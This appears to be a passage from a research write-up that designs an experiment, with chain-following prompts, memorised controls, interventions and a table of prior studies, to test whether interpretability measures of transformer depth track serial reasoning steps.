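A test of whether a measure responds to serial steps must vary the number of steps and hold everything else fixed. Suppose every prompt lists the 32 edges of four separate chains, in random order and with random node names. The prompt gives the last node of one chain as the goal, names one candidate node on each chain, and asks which candidate leads to the goal. All four candidates lie the same number of edges, k, before the ends of their chains, where k ranges from 1 to 8.

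The prompts then have the same length for every k. The four candidates are equally likely to be right, so a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. A candidate's position does not show whether it is on the goal's chain.

The model will probably be less certain when k is large, and both density and the deep-thinking ratio may change with that uncertainty. The researcher should therefore compare prompts with similar output entropy, but the prompts with large k that remain may be unusually easy. At values of k where the model is only guessing, there may be no suitable prompts left, in which case the test can't cover those values.

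Each k also needs a memorised control. The researcher could train the same model on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts per k in the same format, but with the answers assigned at random. Following the edges would give the right answer only a quarter of the time, so a model that gets nearly all of them right must be recalling them. With M for the average value of the measure, the part of its rise that recall can't account for is

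$$\Delta(k) = \big[M_{\text{computed}}(k) - M_{\text{computed}}(1)\big] - \big[M_{\text{recalled}}(k) - M_{\text{recalled}}(1)\big]$$

Suppose an extracted circuit grows from 200 edges at k = 1 to 380 at k = 6. If the circuits for the memorised prompts grow from 200 to 210, then Δ is 170, and much of the growth is related to the search. If they grow from 200 to 350, Δ is only 30, and most of the growth would come from some property of the prompts other than their length, which is fixed.

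The extraction method, including the ablation and the required faithfulness, has to be the same throughout. The researcher should choose these settings on separate prompts before looking at how the measure varies with k. Otherwise the settings that happen to produce a neat rise will look like the right ones.

Finally, researchers have to intervene on the model to find out how many steps it takes. If it climbs one edge at a time, replacing the node it has found after three steps with a node from another chain should make the later steps follow that chain and change the answer to that chain's candidate. The earlier steps should stay the same. For the memorised prompts, the same swap should have little effect on the answer.

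The expected result depends on the mechanism. For k from 1 to 8, climbing one edge at a time takes k steps, while doubling the distance with each step takes 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4. A depth measure that flattens after k = 5 would therefore be right if the model uses doubling, but not if it climbs one edge at a time.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The measure follows the number of steps that interventions reveal, and stays flat on memorised prompts | It tracks serial steps |
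| It rises equally on both kinds of prompt | It responds to some other property of the prompts |
| It rises only until the researcher matches output entropy | It tracks uncertainty |
| It is higher for computed answers than for recalled ones but doesn't change with k | It separates computation from recall |
| It differs between right and wrong answers at each k but doesn't change with k | It predicts correctness |
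| It stays flat in every comparison, although interventions reveal more steps | It doesn't track reasoning in any of the three senses |

A measure that passed on chains could still fail on other tasks. The permutation tasks of He and colleagues are a good second test. Composing even permutations of five objects and adding numbers modulo 60 both have 60 possible answers, and lists of the same length give prompts of the same length, but probably only the addition has a shallow solution at every length. The researcher would still have to check that a model trained on the addition had learned the shallow solution.

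Layer count and NLS depth have the same value for every prompt, so testing them requires comparing models. The researcher would train models of different depths, with the same number of parameters, on the same data and record the largest k each can solve.

### Which parts researchers have done

Existing studies cover most of the ingredients separately.

| Part of the test | Closest study | What is missing |
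|---|---|---|
| Known steps, fixed number of edges, interventions on intermediate results | Brinkmann and colleagues | a general measure, a memorised control |
| Different numbers of layers at the same size and with the same training | Ye and colleagues | models whose NLS depth doesn't follow their layer count |
| Different numbers of steps in large models | Xu and colleagues | fixed prompt length |
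| Protection against memorised answers | Yang and colleagues, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* | more than two hops |
| Familiar and unfamiliar facts at each hop | *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* | longer chains |
| Interventions on features in an attribution graph | Hanna and Ameisen | a controlled number of steps |

Prompt length makes Xu and colleagues' graphs hard to reuse. A graph with three branches has 9 edges when the path length is 3 and 15 when it is 5, so density and circuit size could change even if the search didn't. Curth and colleagues' family stories have the same problem, since a longer chain of relations makes a longer story.

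Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model is probably the easiest place to start. It has only 1.2 million parameters, its code is public, and every tree has 15 edges however long the path is. A researcher could calculate effective depth, computation density and the path lengths of attribution graphs for the model's first move on each tree, and compare them with its known mechanism. The depth measures should rise until the goal is five edges away and then stop rising.
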